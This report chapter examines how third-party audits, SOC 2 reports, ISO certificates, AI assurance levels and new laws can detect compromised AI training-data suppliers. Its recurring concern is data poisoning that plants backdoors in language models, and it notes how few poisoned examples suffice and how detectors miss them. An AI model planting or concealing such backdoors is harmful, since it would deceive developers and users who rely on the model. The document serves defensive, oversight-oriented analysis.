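At Level 5, RAND allows no exceptions, so an engineer may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to repair a system that has stopped working. At Level 4, a developer can approve a program without a thorough security review if there is "an important business need". RAND expects that popular machine-learning platforms would fail such a review because they have so many dependencies, and that securing or replacing them would take a very large effort. A developer in a hurry could therefore use the exception for the software that handles its training data and weights.

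## What a third-party audit examines

Outsiders can't see how often a developer makes exceptions to its security rules, or whether a data supplier follows the procedures it describes to customers. A third-party audit is one way to find out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. The aim is to establish whether the claims are accurate, whether the organisation meets a stated standard, or both.

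Customers need to know which criteria and evidence the auditor used before they rely on the result.

### Audits and similar checks

Companies offer several other kinds of evidence about their security, and people often call all of them audits.

| Check | What someone examines | Criteria | Who usually sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier questionnaire | The supplier's answers about itself | The customer's questions | The customer |
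| Penetration test | Computer systems, by trying to break into them | Targets and rules that both sides set beforehand | The organisation that ordered it, and sometimes its customers |
| Model evaluation | A model's abilities and behaviour | A benchmark or a list of dangerous abilities | The developer, and the public if the developer publishes it |
| Certification | How an organisation manages a type of risk | A published standard, such as ISO 27001 | Anyone can see the certificate, but few see the detailed findings |
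| Audit | Records, systems, practices and claims | A standard, a contract, a law or the organisation's own promises | Whoever the terms allow, from a few customers to the public |

A certification body audits an organisation before issuing a certificate, but the certificate usually gives only the standard, the activities covered and an expiry date.

Penetration testers look for unexpected weaknesses and try to combine several small ones into a serious attack. Brundage and colleagues consider this a better way to assess security than working through a fixed checklist. A tester's report is strong evidence of the weaknesses it describes but much weaker evidence that there are no others.

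Most outside evaluators of advanced models had only the same access as ordinary users at the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues. With that access, an evaluator can test what a model does but can't find out where its training data came from.

Suppose a criminal steals a contractor's account at a data supplier and uses it to add poisoned examples. In a questionnaire, the supplier might truthfully answer that it requires strong passwords. A penetration tester might discover how the criminal got in, but would not normally read the examples. An evaluator who tested a model trained on those examples would probably see nothing odd unless the tests included the trigger. An auditor who compared login records with the list of contractors might notice that one contractor had suddenly started working from another country.

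### Auditing a training-data supplier

A hypothetical company sells AI developers a set of 200,000 questions and answers that 900 contractors wrote. It claims that it checked every contractor's identity, has a second person review every example, and records every later change. A customer asks for an independent audit of these claims.

The auditor and the company first agree on which claims, systems and dates the audit will cover, and whether it will include subcontractors. If a recruitment agency checks the contractors' identities and the audit leaves the agency out, the auditor has to take those checks on trust.

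Next, the auditor maps how data moves by following a training example from the contractor's computer to the file the customer receives. The map shows every place where the company stores or changes the example, and every person and program that can alter it. The auditor might discover a spelling-correction program that nobody had mentioned, running under an account that can rewrite the whole dataset.

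To test access controls, the auditor gets directly from the system a list of accounts that can alter training examples and compares it with the current staff list. The auditor can also try to change an approved example from an account that should not have permission. If the attempt succeeds, the system does not enforce the written access policy.

The auditor then traces selected records to their source. For 60 examples from the delivered dataset, the auditor looks for the contractor's identity check, the original submission and the reviewer's approval. This can reveal examples that entered the dataset by another route. The auditor can also work forwards, from 60 original submissions to the delivered file, to find examples that someone changed or dropped. The auditor has to choose the records, because a company that chose them could avoid its worst ones.

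An auditor who compares the logs with the written procedures may find that people record a step as done without doing it properly. For instance, the procedure may require reviewers to read each example before approving it, while the log shows that one reviewer approved 1,200 examples in an hour, or one every three seconds, which is too fast to have read them properly.

Finally, the auditor reports the exceptions, which are cases where a control did not work as the company described. For example, the auditor might report that 3 of the 60 examples had no identity check and include the company's explanation. The auditor then judges whether the exceptions are serious enough to undermine the claim. Customers should read the exceptions even when the auditor's opinion is favourable, because one that seems minor to the auditor may matter to a developer worried about poisoning.

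Poisoned examples could still get through an audit that finds no exceptions. If all 60 sampled examples have an identity check, the auditor still can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, that nearly 5% of all the examples lack one. That would be almost 10,000 examples, and the backdoor in *SilentCall* needed only 750. The audit also tests the company's procedures, and a dishonest contractor with a genuine identity could follow all of them. The reviewer might approve the poisoned examples because they look like good work.

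### Whether a control exists and whether it worked

Many suppliers offer customers a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the supplier's controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, though a report doesn't have to cover all five. Processing integrity is particularly relevant for a data supplier because it concerns whether systems process data completely, accurately and with authorisation.

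A SOC 2 Type 1 report describes a supplier's controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report covers a period, usually 6 to 12 months (Wolters Kluwer, 2022). For Type 1, the auditor checks whether the supplier has designed suitable controls and put them in place. For Type 2, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked, using random samples from the whole period, according to Wolf & Company's *SOC Report Testing Expectations for a Type 1 & Type 2 Report*.

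For example, a supplier may have a rule to remove people's access when they leave. A Type 1 auditor can confirm that the rule exists and that the supplier has a reasonable way of applying it. For a Type 2 audit, the Cloud Security Alliance describes sampling people who left during the period and checking the records to see whether the supplier removed their access. The Type 2 test gives much better evidence that access is removed, which matters because a forgotten account could let a former employee alter the data.

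The difference between Type 1 and Type 2 audits would have mattered in LiteLLM's second compromise, in October 2026. According to Jensen and Wang, the company had relaxed its approval rule that week, and the attacker approved a malicious release with an engineer's stolen token. A Type 1 auditor who visited a month earlier could have correctly reported that a separate device had to approve every release. A Type 2 auditor whose audit period included that week might have found the exception by sampling releases, but only after the attack.

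According to the US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, a favourable Type 2 opinion gives reasonable assurance that the supplier met its own service commitments and system requirements, judged against the relevant criteria. If a data supplier has not promised to screen for poisoned data, its auditor may have no reason to test whether it does.

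A supplier can also leave its subcontractors out of the report. The carve-out method excludes the controls of a subcontractor that provides part of the service, while the inclusive method requires the auditor to examine them too. A developer that buys data should check which method the report uses, especially if another company recruits the contractors or hosts the data. A related examination, SOC for Cybersecurity, normally covers an organisation's whole cybersecurity programme, including controls that outside companies operate, and doesn't offer the carve-out method.

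Auditors restrict SOC 2 reports to the supplier and to readers who know enough about the system, such as customers, business partners and regulators. This lets auditors describe their tests in more detail, but somebody who downloads a model usually can't read the reports on the companies that supplied its training data.

### What the ISO certificates cover

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. It requires an organisation to identify its risks, choose controls to reduce them, assign responsibility and check regularly that the system works. The 2022 edition lists 93 controls to consider, covering areas such as access rights, malware, secure software development and suppliers. The organisation records which controls it uses and why it has left any out.

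ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI. It requires organisations to assess how their AI systems could affect people and to manage those systems from development to retirement. It also covers the quality and provenance of data, and the division of responsibilities between an organisation and its suppliers. It is therefore more relevant to poisoned data than ISO 27001, which mainly protects information the organisation already has.

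Neither standard includes a test that a poisoned dataset would fail. They don't specify how many documents to inspect, which detectors to use or how often a detector may miss poison. An organisation could identify poisoning as a risk, respond by having staff read a small random sample, and show a certification auditor that it does this every month. Its certificate would be accurate even though the sample would almost never catch a few hundred poisoned documents in a large dataset.

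A certificate also covers only the activities in its stated scope. A data company might certify its head office and main software platform but not the team that collects web pages. Certificates usually last three years, with shorter annual audits in between, so they are better evidence of how an organisation generally manages security than of how it handled a particular dataset.

### Four levels of assurance for AI developers

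A third-party audit of the developer itself can range from a brief review to years of close monitoring. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish these audits. Assurance means justified confidence in the auditor's conclusion, so a high level does not by itself mean that the developer is safe, since an auditor could be very confident that a company's security is poor.

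| Level | Auditor's access | Duration | Confidence in the conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Several versions of a model through an online interface, plus some internal documents and written statements | Usually a few weeks | Some, but it relies heavily on what the company says | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed training, and any deliberate concealment |
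| 2: moderate | Some access to the model's internals, samples of training logs, parts of the training data, and interviews with staff | At least several months | Moderate, mostly from direct evidence | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | All models and training data, and authority to examine any process or decision | Several years | The conclusion is very likely to be true | Extremely sophisticated deception, and tampered hardware |
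| 4: very high | Records designed to reveal tampering, checks on the hardware, and inspections at short notice | Continuous | High, even if the company tries hard to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion, and unknown flaws in established cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for all developers of frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They suggest this group could include any company that, in the past year, has produced a system within three months of the state of the art.

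They roughly estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1, $1 million or more at level 2, and several million dollars a year at the top two levels. In January 2026, they considered level 1 achievable immediately and expected level 2 to become feasible by mid-2026. Levels 3 and 4 still needed research.

Level 1 is a modest baseline. The paper acknowledges that such engagements would not count as audits under some standards in other fields. It names METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage as one of the first at this level. Staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, contributed to the paper, as did staff from several other organisations that could gain work if developers adopted the proposal. This is a reason to want other people's views on how much auditing is worth paying for, but not a reason to reject the levels, since the paper is quite frank about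 what each would miss.

Differences in access to training data matter especially for supply-chain security. At level 1, the auditor gets only the company's statements about how it trained the model. At level 2, the auditor sees parts of the data and can check whether selected records have a known source, but is unlikely to find rare poisoned records. At level 3, the auditor can examine all the data, but would still have to recognise the poisoned records.

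The levels mainly describe how far an auditor can rule out mistakes and deception by the developer. In a supply-chain attack, however, the developer may be honest and unaware of the attack. If a supplier has deceived the developer, the auditor may be deceived too, even with access to all of the developer's records. Brundage and colleagues accept that unknown problems in open-source code could remain even at level 3. Their levels also describe access to the developer, so auditors would need separate permission to inspect its data suppliers.

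However, the paper includes tampering and sabotage among the risks that auditors should examine, and gives a good reason to look beyond the finished model. A company may protect its public service well while leaving its training machines or stored weights exposed. An auditor who tested only the service could assess it accurately and still give a misleading impression of the company's security. A useful supply-chain audit would therefore examine how the developer approves packages and datasets, and whether its staff have bypassed those approvals.

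### What an outside check found in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a public dataset of links to billions of images, with captions, that developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported that the dataset included images of child sexual abuse. Researchers identified 3,226 suspected instances, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*.

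Fortune (2023) reports that the investigation began when another researcher became suspicious of keywords in a public dataset and alerted David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report. LAION, the nonprofit that made the dataset, said it used "rigorous filters" to remove illegal content before publication, but did not explain how the images got past them.

Thiel's team mainly used tools such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which computes a fingerprint of an image. Unlike an ordinary hash, this fingerprint stays similar if someone resizes or recompresses the image. The team compared the fingerprints with lists of known abuse images that child-protection organisations maintain, and did not look at the images. They reported the matches to the authorised organisation in the United States, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where it could.

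The 1,008 confirmed instances are very strong evidence that the dataset contained abuse images, but they are a minimum. The lists contain only images already identified, so new ones would not match. Some of the other 2,218 suspected instances may also be abuse images, since the Canadian centre could not check every match.

LAION temporarily withdrew LAION-5B and an older dataset, LAION-400M. In 2024 researchers said they had deleted more than 2,000 links to suspected abuse images, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Removing the links from the published list did not change copies that people had already downloaded or models they had already trained.

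The investigation was not a conventional audit, because LAION had not commissioned it, but the investigators were independent, had a clear criterion and got outside confirmation of their results. They could do this only because the dataset was public. Nobody outside Anthropic and its suppliers could check the private datasets that Anthropic mentions but does not name in its public summary this way.

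### Why known images are easier to find than poison

The confirmed images made up fewer than one in five million of LAION-5B's links. Their rarity was not much of an obstacle to finding them, because a program can compare every image it can download with a list of known abuse images. Experts had already done the difficult work of deciding which images show abuse.

No such list exists for a new poisoning attack, because an attacker can write documents that match nothing seen before. A poisoned document may also be harmless on its own, unlike an abuse image, which is illegal wherever it appears. The backdoor may come from a few hundred documents that pair the same phrase with the same response. In *Phantom Transfer*, a judge that knew the attack method and the target still missed more than 94% of the poisoned examples.

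If someone discovers an attack and publishes fingerprints of the poisoned documents, other developers can search their own datasets for copies and find out which of their models trained on them. This matching works less well if the attacker has reworded each copy. Auditors could reasonably ask whether a supplier runs such searches and how quickly it adds new fingerprints, but a clean result would only rule out known poisoned documents.

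### What the law requires

An Illinois law will require large AI developers to have independent audits but sets no specific duties for their suppliers. The European Union's AI Act mentions data poisoning and poisoned components but lets many companies assess themselves.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require such audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The annual audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

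The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. These rules are weaker than those Brundage and colleagues propose for level 3, where someone other than the audited company would have to pay. The auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, though the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises.

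Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. The public will learn whether the auditor found substantial compliance, but perhaps not which supplier or system caused a problem. A developer that fails to have the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations.

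The auditor must check whether the developer has written, published and followed a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The law does not require the plan to cover outside datasets, software packages or pretrained models. The closest requirement is that the plan describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer.

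That wording seems to cover a malicious package that rewrote the stored weights. Whether it covers poisoned data is much less clear, because the developer authorises the training that changes the weights. A developer could still bring its suppliers into the audit by including them in its plan, since the auditor must check whether the developer follows that plan. The developer must also describe how it incorporates national and international standards, some of which cover suppliers.

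A developer that discovered a backdoor before anyone used it might also have no duty to tell the state. Under the law, unauthorised modification of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, unless the case meets another part of the definition.

The EU's rule is more specific about the threat. For high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data and on "pre-trained components used in training". This clearly includes the supply chain. "Where appropriate" leaves room for argument about how much a company has to do, and the article does not set a detection rate or a testing method.

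Technical standards should fill in some of the detail. A draft European standard, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, covers data and model poisoning in almost the same words as the Act. The EU gave delays in preparing such standards as one reason for amending the Act in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The requirements for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

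Even then, an outside body will examine only some of these systems. For most Annex III uses, the company that provides the system assesses its own compliance. Where the Act requires an outside assessment, an approved organisation called a notified body usually carries it out. The 2026 amendment makes the EU's AI Office responsible for these assessments when a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office must delegate the work to notified bodies, and the company pays for it.

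Article 15 also applies to complete systems. The Joint Research Centre's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, which analysed the original proposal for the law, notes that models are essential components of AI systems but not systems on their own. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's language model would have to consider whether that model was poisoned, although it probably couldn't inspect the model's training data.

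The language model's developer has different duties. Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models, requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure but does not mention poisoning. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in both articles. An obvious shortcoming for supply chains is that the Act mentions poisoning in the rules for the hiring tool's maker, even though the language model's developer chose the data.

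## Why audited suppliers can still be compromised

When attackers published malware under LiteLLM's name in March 2026, the company was advertising SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certifications on its website. In September it announced a new SOC 2 report, and six weeks later attackers published malware under its name again. An anonymous critic has accused the startup behind the earlier certificates of faking evidence. But even an honest and competent audit can miss the weaknesses that attackers use.

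### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a San Francisco startup, sells software that helps companies collect evidence for security audits. It handled LiteLLM's earlier certification, according to a TechCrunch report cited by the news site TechInformed.

Less than a week before the March attack, a pseudonymous employee of a Delve customer published a long list of accusations against Delve. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) describes logging in to find forms already filled in, including minutes of board meetings that never happened. Customers could accept the forms with a click. Delve also gave DeepDelver's company a public web page listing its security measures before the company had done any work. The page mentioned a penetration test and data-recovery exercises that, according to DeepDelver, never took place.

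DeepDelver's company went along with some of this. Its staff adopted policies they knew were inaccurate because they had no time to rewrite them.

The accusations about auditors are more serious. DeepDelver alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, that more than 99% of its customers over six months used one of two audit firms, and that these firms approved the reports without real checks. If so, the customers did not get the independent opinion they paid for.

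These claims rest partly on a leaked spreadsheet of customers' audit reports. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the security research company IANS, summarises the analysis of these reports. Of 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 contained nearly identical passages with the same grammatical errors. All 259 Type 2 reports had word-for-word identical conclusions, including a sentence with a missing word.

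Identical wording is fairly weak evidence by itself, because honest auditors also reuse templates and may not notice a missing word. The allegation that some conclusions existed before the audit period ended is much more damaging, because a Type 2 opinion has to cover the whole period.

Delve denies faking evidence or signing audit reports. It says it provides templates, and that independent, licensed firms examine the evidence and issue the reports. On 24 March, the day of the LiteLLM attack, Delve offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. It also promised to label its templates more clearly and let customers see its communications with auditors. Delve did not discuss the identical conclusions in the announcement.

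According to Infinity Compliance, Delve later parted ways with Y Combinator, the startup programme that had backed it. The split doesn't settle whether the allegations are true, and none of these accounts reports a finding by a court, a regulator or an accounting body.

### LiteLLM's new auditor

On 30 March, LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would repeat both certifications with Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and look for independent auditors. The announcement did not mention Delve.

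On 8 September, LiteLLM announced in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* that an independent auditor had validated its controls. The post omits the auditor's name, the period and the systems covered, so customers have to request the report to find out what the auditor examined.

None of the published accounts of the March attack suggests that Delve's work contributed to it. The attackers got in through Trivy, the compromised security scanner, and could have done so even if LiteLLM's certificates had been reliable. A good auditor might have objected to the long-lived passwords in the build pipeline or the unpinned scanner, but SOC 2's criteria are general, and each company chooses its own controls to meet them. An auditor could have correctly confirmed that only authorised staff could change the pipeline, and the scanner would still have been able to read the passwords.

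Jeff Brown, a security expert at IANS, likewise says that Type 2 reports in general were "never meant to be a security guarantee".

### Checking the auditor

IANS advises companies to guard against false certificates by getting written confirmation that the auditors designed and carried out their own tests, and by asking whether the auditors have a business relationship with the company that supplies the compliance software. It also suggests picking five to ten advertised controls at random and checking that each has current evidence. An AI developer could ask to watch a data supplier do this check.

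Spot checks would probably expose a supplier that had invented most of its controls. If half the controls on a supplier's list don't exist, a random sample of seven would fail to include a missing one less than 1% of the time. If only one control in 20 is missing, the same sample would fail to include it about two times in three.

Written confirmation is less useful, because an auditor willing to sign a false report could sign a false letter too. Customers also see only their own suppliers' reports, so they cannot tell that hundreds of other companies received the same conclusions. In this case, the pattern became visible only after a leak. A body that routinely collected reports could have looked for it much earlier.

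### Controls that change between audits

LiteLLM relaxed its release approval rule during the week of the October attack. An auditor who tests a sample of releases once a year could easily miss such a brief change.

Suppose a company publishes 250 releases a year, five of them under a relaxed rule. An auditor who examines 25 releases at random has about a 41% chance of including at least one of those five.

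The best remedy is continuous monitoring, in which a program regularly compares the supplier's settings with the approved ones and reports any difference. On LiteLLM's systems, such a program could have detected the relaxed approval rule, the attacker's removal of restrictions on the release repository, and the change that made the pipeline fetch code from somewhere else.

Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to audit findings, so that a finding would lapse automatically when one of its assumptions stopped being true. For example, an auditor might have concluded that LiteLLM's releases were well protected as long as a separate device approved each one. That conclusion would have lapsed when the company relaxed the rule, and customers could have stopped accepting new releases until the rule was restored. Major changes and serious incidents would also trigger a new review.

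An alert only helps if someone sees it and acts on it. LiteLLM's staff had relaxed the rule deliberately, so they might have dismissed a warning about it as expected. The malicious release also appeared before dawn in California, when they might not have seen an alert. A monitor that could block releases would have been more useful than one that sent an email, though it would also have delayed legitimate fixes.

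The monitor also has to be beyond the attacker's control. In October the attacker had owner access to LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and could probably have switched off a monitor that depended on that account. An outside company with read-only access to the settings could run the monitor, which would make it harder to disable.

Customers should find out what a "continuously monitored" supplier monitors. DeepDelver claims that most of Delve's connections to customers' systems were only places to upload screenshots. A screenshot shows a setting at one moment, so, like an annual visit, it can't show later changes.

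Some failures last long enough for an ordinary audit to find them. The master key behind the October attack still worked 136 days after LiteLLM exposed it, although the company had listed it for cancellation. An auditor who asked for proof that each key on that list had stopped working would have found that this one still worked. LiteLLM's new audit took place between the end of March and early September, so the auditor may well have been at work while the key was still valid.

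### Suppliers outside the audit

An auditor could still have missed the exposed key, because it belonged to LiteLLM's agent tool, which Jensen and Wang describe as an experimental project. Companies often limit a security audit to the product they sell, which could easily exclude an experiment. But this experiment held a token that allowed changes to the product's code. An audit should therefore cover every system that could alter the product, including any the company calls experimental.

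An audited supplier can also be compromised through another company's software. Mercor, a data contractor, could have followed its own procedures perfectly and still installed the malware used in its breach. If an AI laboratory had audited Mercor early in March, the auditor could have found the weakness that led to the breach only by noticing that Mercor used LiteLLM, examining LiteLLM's build pipeline, finding Trivy there, and then discovering that Trivy's makers had failed to replace all their stolen credentials.

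SOC 2 includes a criterion on managing vendors, as TechInformed notes, but a company may think of vendors as the businesses it pays. Trivy is free, and a programmer can add it to a pipeline without signing a contract or telling the purchasing department. Security tools such as Trivy deserve particular attention because they often need access to the systems they check, and staff may be less suspicious of them.

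A developer can require its suppliers to audit their own suppliers, but this quickly becomes impractical. DeepDelver says Delve's final price for SOC 2 was $6,000. Even at that price, auditing each of the 11,508 packages in Cesarano and Monperrus's reference stack separately would cost about $69 million. Many packages are also maintained only by volunteers, who have no reason to accept an audit.

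It makes more sense to audit the few suppliers with the most access and limit what everything else can do. After the March attack, for example, LiteLLM planned to run security scans and publishing in separate environments, according to Dholakia and Jaff. An auditor can test that separation by running a harmless program in the scanning environment and checking whether it can read the other environments' secrets.

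The separation did not stop the October attack, which took another route to the same pipeline. An auditor who checks only whether a company has fixed the weakness behind its last breach can miss such routes.

### What auditors are allowed to see

Suppliers have good reasons to keep some things from auditors. A data contractor may hold instructions from several competing laboratories, and a model developer may not want outsiders to handle its weights. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually give outside assessors non-public information under individually negotiated contracts, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessments. An auditor's conclusion may therefore be accurate but cover only the part of the company it was allowed to see.

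A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Alternatively, a program, possibly an AI model, could analyse the material and give the auditor only the results.

For datasets, it could work quite well for an auditor to send the supplier a program that searches for known poisoned documents, which the supplier could run without handing over the data. To confirm that the program had searched the right dataset, it could include the dataset's hash in its results, and the customer could compare that with the hash of the dataset it received. But the auditor would also have to make sure that the supplier hadn't altered the program or its output.

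None of this helps an auditor recognise new poison, which was hard to spot in the Phantom Transfer experiments even with full access to the data. An AI summary of a dataset could be even less informative, because it would leave out most of the examples. Full access mainly helps an auditor check where data came from and who changed it.

### Finding people who can judge both security and machine learning

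A supply-chain audit needs people who understand computer security and people who understand how models learn. For example, a security specialist might discover that a contractor can change 500 training examples without approval and call this a minor problem because the dataset contains millions. Someone familiar with data-poisoning experiments would know that 500 examples can be enough to create some backdoors, but might not notice that the contractor's account had no two-factor authentication.

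Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit firms lacking some of the necessary skills form consortia or hire subcontractors. They also propose an accreditation programme with several grades and separate endorsements for specialities, so that customers could see whether an auditor was qualified to examine training data as well as office computers.

Specialists who divide the work can miss risks that span their areas. In the example above, each specialist could write a correct report without anyone working out what an attacker could do to the model with the contractor's stolen account. The team therefore needs at least one person who can trace an attack from the stolen account to the finished model. Accreditation could identify such people but would not quickly train more of them, and Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028.

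### Auditors as targets

A thorough audit leaves the auditor with information that would help someone attack the supplier. The working papers may include a map of the supplier's systems, a list of accounts with special access and a description of controls that failed. If the auditor also has accounts on those systems, an attacker may be able to get in through those accounts.

The Delve affair shows that confidential audit reports can leak. DeepDelver writes that a few hundred customers received an email saying that a publicly accessible spreadsheet had exposed their reports. The leak gave critics their evidence, but it could equally have helped an attacker find a poorly protected company. The danger is greater when one firm audits hundreds of suppliers, because an intruder who breaks into that firm can learn about all of them.

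Auditors can submit to audits themselves. For example, METR commissioned a SOC 2 examination of a platform it uses. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) is a Type 1 report, so it covers only the design of the platform's security controls on 1 August 2025. Someone would also have to check METR's auditor, and any such chain of checks ends with an auditor no one else has checked.

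Reducing what auditors keep is more reliable than adding another audit. A supplier can give auditors temporary read-only accounts and have them inspect the most sensitive records on the supplier's machines. An intruder in the auditor's office would then find less to steal. The auditor would still know some of the supplier's weaknesses, and working on the supplier's machines would make it harder to keep independent evidence of what the auditor saw.

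### Who pays the auditor

The supplier usually chooses and pays the auditor, while its customers suffer if the audit is poor. A supplier that only needs a certificate to win a contract has a reason to prefer a quick, cheap audit. DeepDelver describes one such purchase, in which Delve first quoted a company $15,000 for SOC 2, then cut the price to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 certification and a penetration test when the company threatened to go to a competitor. The company signed within a day, despite what DeepDelver now calls "many red flags".

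Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit body to oversee AI auditors, with the power to withdraw accreditation from bad ones. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges. Such a body could compare hundreds of reports and have a good chance of spotting copied conclusions.

The record of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) shows that inspecting auditors is not enough. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, the accountant Oliver describes BF Borgers, an audit firm that the US Securities and Exchange Commission eventually charged with fabricating documents in more than 1,500 filings. The PCAOB had found deficiencies in 29 of the 30 audits it inspected, yet the firm suffered few consequences for years. An AI oversight body would need to suspend auditors quickly, which is difficult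 if there are few others to replace them.

SOC 2 auditors already need a licence. Oliver points out that the accountants' institute, state boards and the Securities and Exchange Commission each have some authority, but that it is unclear who checks reports on private companies. A new accreditation scheme could have the same problem unless one body has a clear duty to investigate complaints.

Compulsory rotation would make suppliers change auditors every few years. An auditor who is going to lose a client anyway has less reason to please it, and a new one may notice what the last one had stopped questioning. However, the new auditor has to learn the supplier's systems and may miss things the old one knew about. Rotation also does little if the supplier can choose another lenient firm. DeepDelver alleges that Delve switched audit firms whenever critics began to question the one it was using.

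A related proposal from Brundage and colleagues is a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, in either direction. This would make it harder for an auditor to go easy on a future employer, but it would also keep some of the few qualified people from taking jobs they could do well.

Legal liability can make false claims expensive. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the US Department of Justice recovered almost $40 million in 2025 from eight organisations, including defence contractors and a research university, in cases about cybersecurity compliance. The average of about $5 million is enough to worry a small data supplier but not one of the largest AI developers. The department brings these cases to protect government money, so they offer little help to a private laboratory that relied on a false certificate.

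Suing auditors would put direct pressure on them, but auditors who fear lawsuits may write narrower conclusions or refuse the clients that most need checking. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. The protection would need a strict definition of good practice, or it would also shield auditors who follow a weak checklist.

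If a public body both paid and appointed auditors, suppliers could no longer choose the most agreeable one. The objections are that taxpayers would pay for a service that mostly benefits private companies, and that a government might favour particular developers or cut the budget. Charging all suppliers a fee and letting an independent body assign the auditors would spare taxpayers the cost, but would not remove the risk of political influence.

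Insurers are another possible source of money. An insurer that pays for breaches has good reason to want accurate audits, unless its policies exclude AI risks. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' requests for such exclusions.

For data suppliers, the most promising arrangement may be for several customers to choose an auditor together and split the fee. Poisoned data would harm these customers, so they have more reason than the supplier to want problems found. Competing laboratories would find this hard to organise, and the auditor would have to keep each customer's methods secret from the others. The arrangement also would not help with free software, which has many users but no paying customers to fund an audit.

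### Whether certified companies have fewer breaches

LiteLLM's two compromises show that certification doesn't guarantee security. Determining whether it reduces the risk would require comparing certified suppliers with similar uncertified ones.

Comparing breach rates at certified and uncertified companies could mislead in either direction. Companies that already take security seriously may be more likely to seek a certificate, which would make certification look more effective than it is. But customers tend to demand certificates from suppliers that hold valuable data, and those suppliers attract more attackers. Certified companies may also keep better logs and so discover breaches that others miss.

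False certificates would also make genuine audits look less effective than they are. Suppose a genuine audit cuts a supplier's yearly chance of a breach from 4% to 2%, but a third of certificates come from auditors who checked nothing. The average for certified suppliers would then be about 2.7%, which would still be the right figure for a customer who can't tell which certificates are genuine.

A better study would follow the same suppliers before and after certification and compare them with similar companies that were certified later. It would be especially informative if the timing of certification depended on something outside the suppliers' control, such as a large customer suddenly requiring certificates. Even that study would probably provide little evidence about poisoned data, because a supplier that unknowingly delivered a poisoned dataset would count as having had no breach unless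 somebody found the poison.
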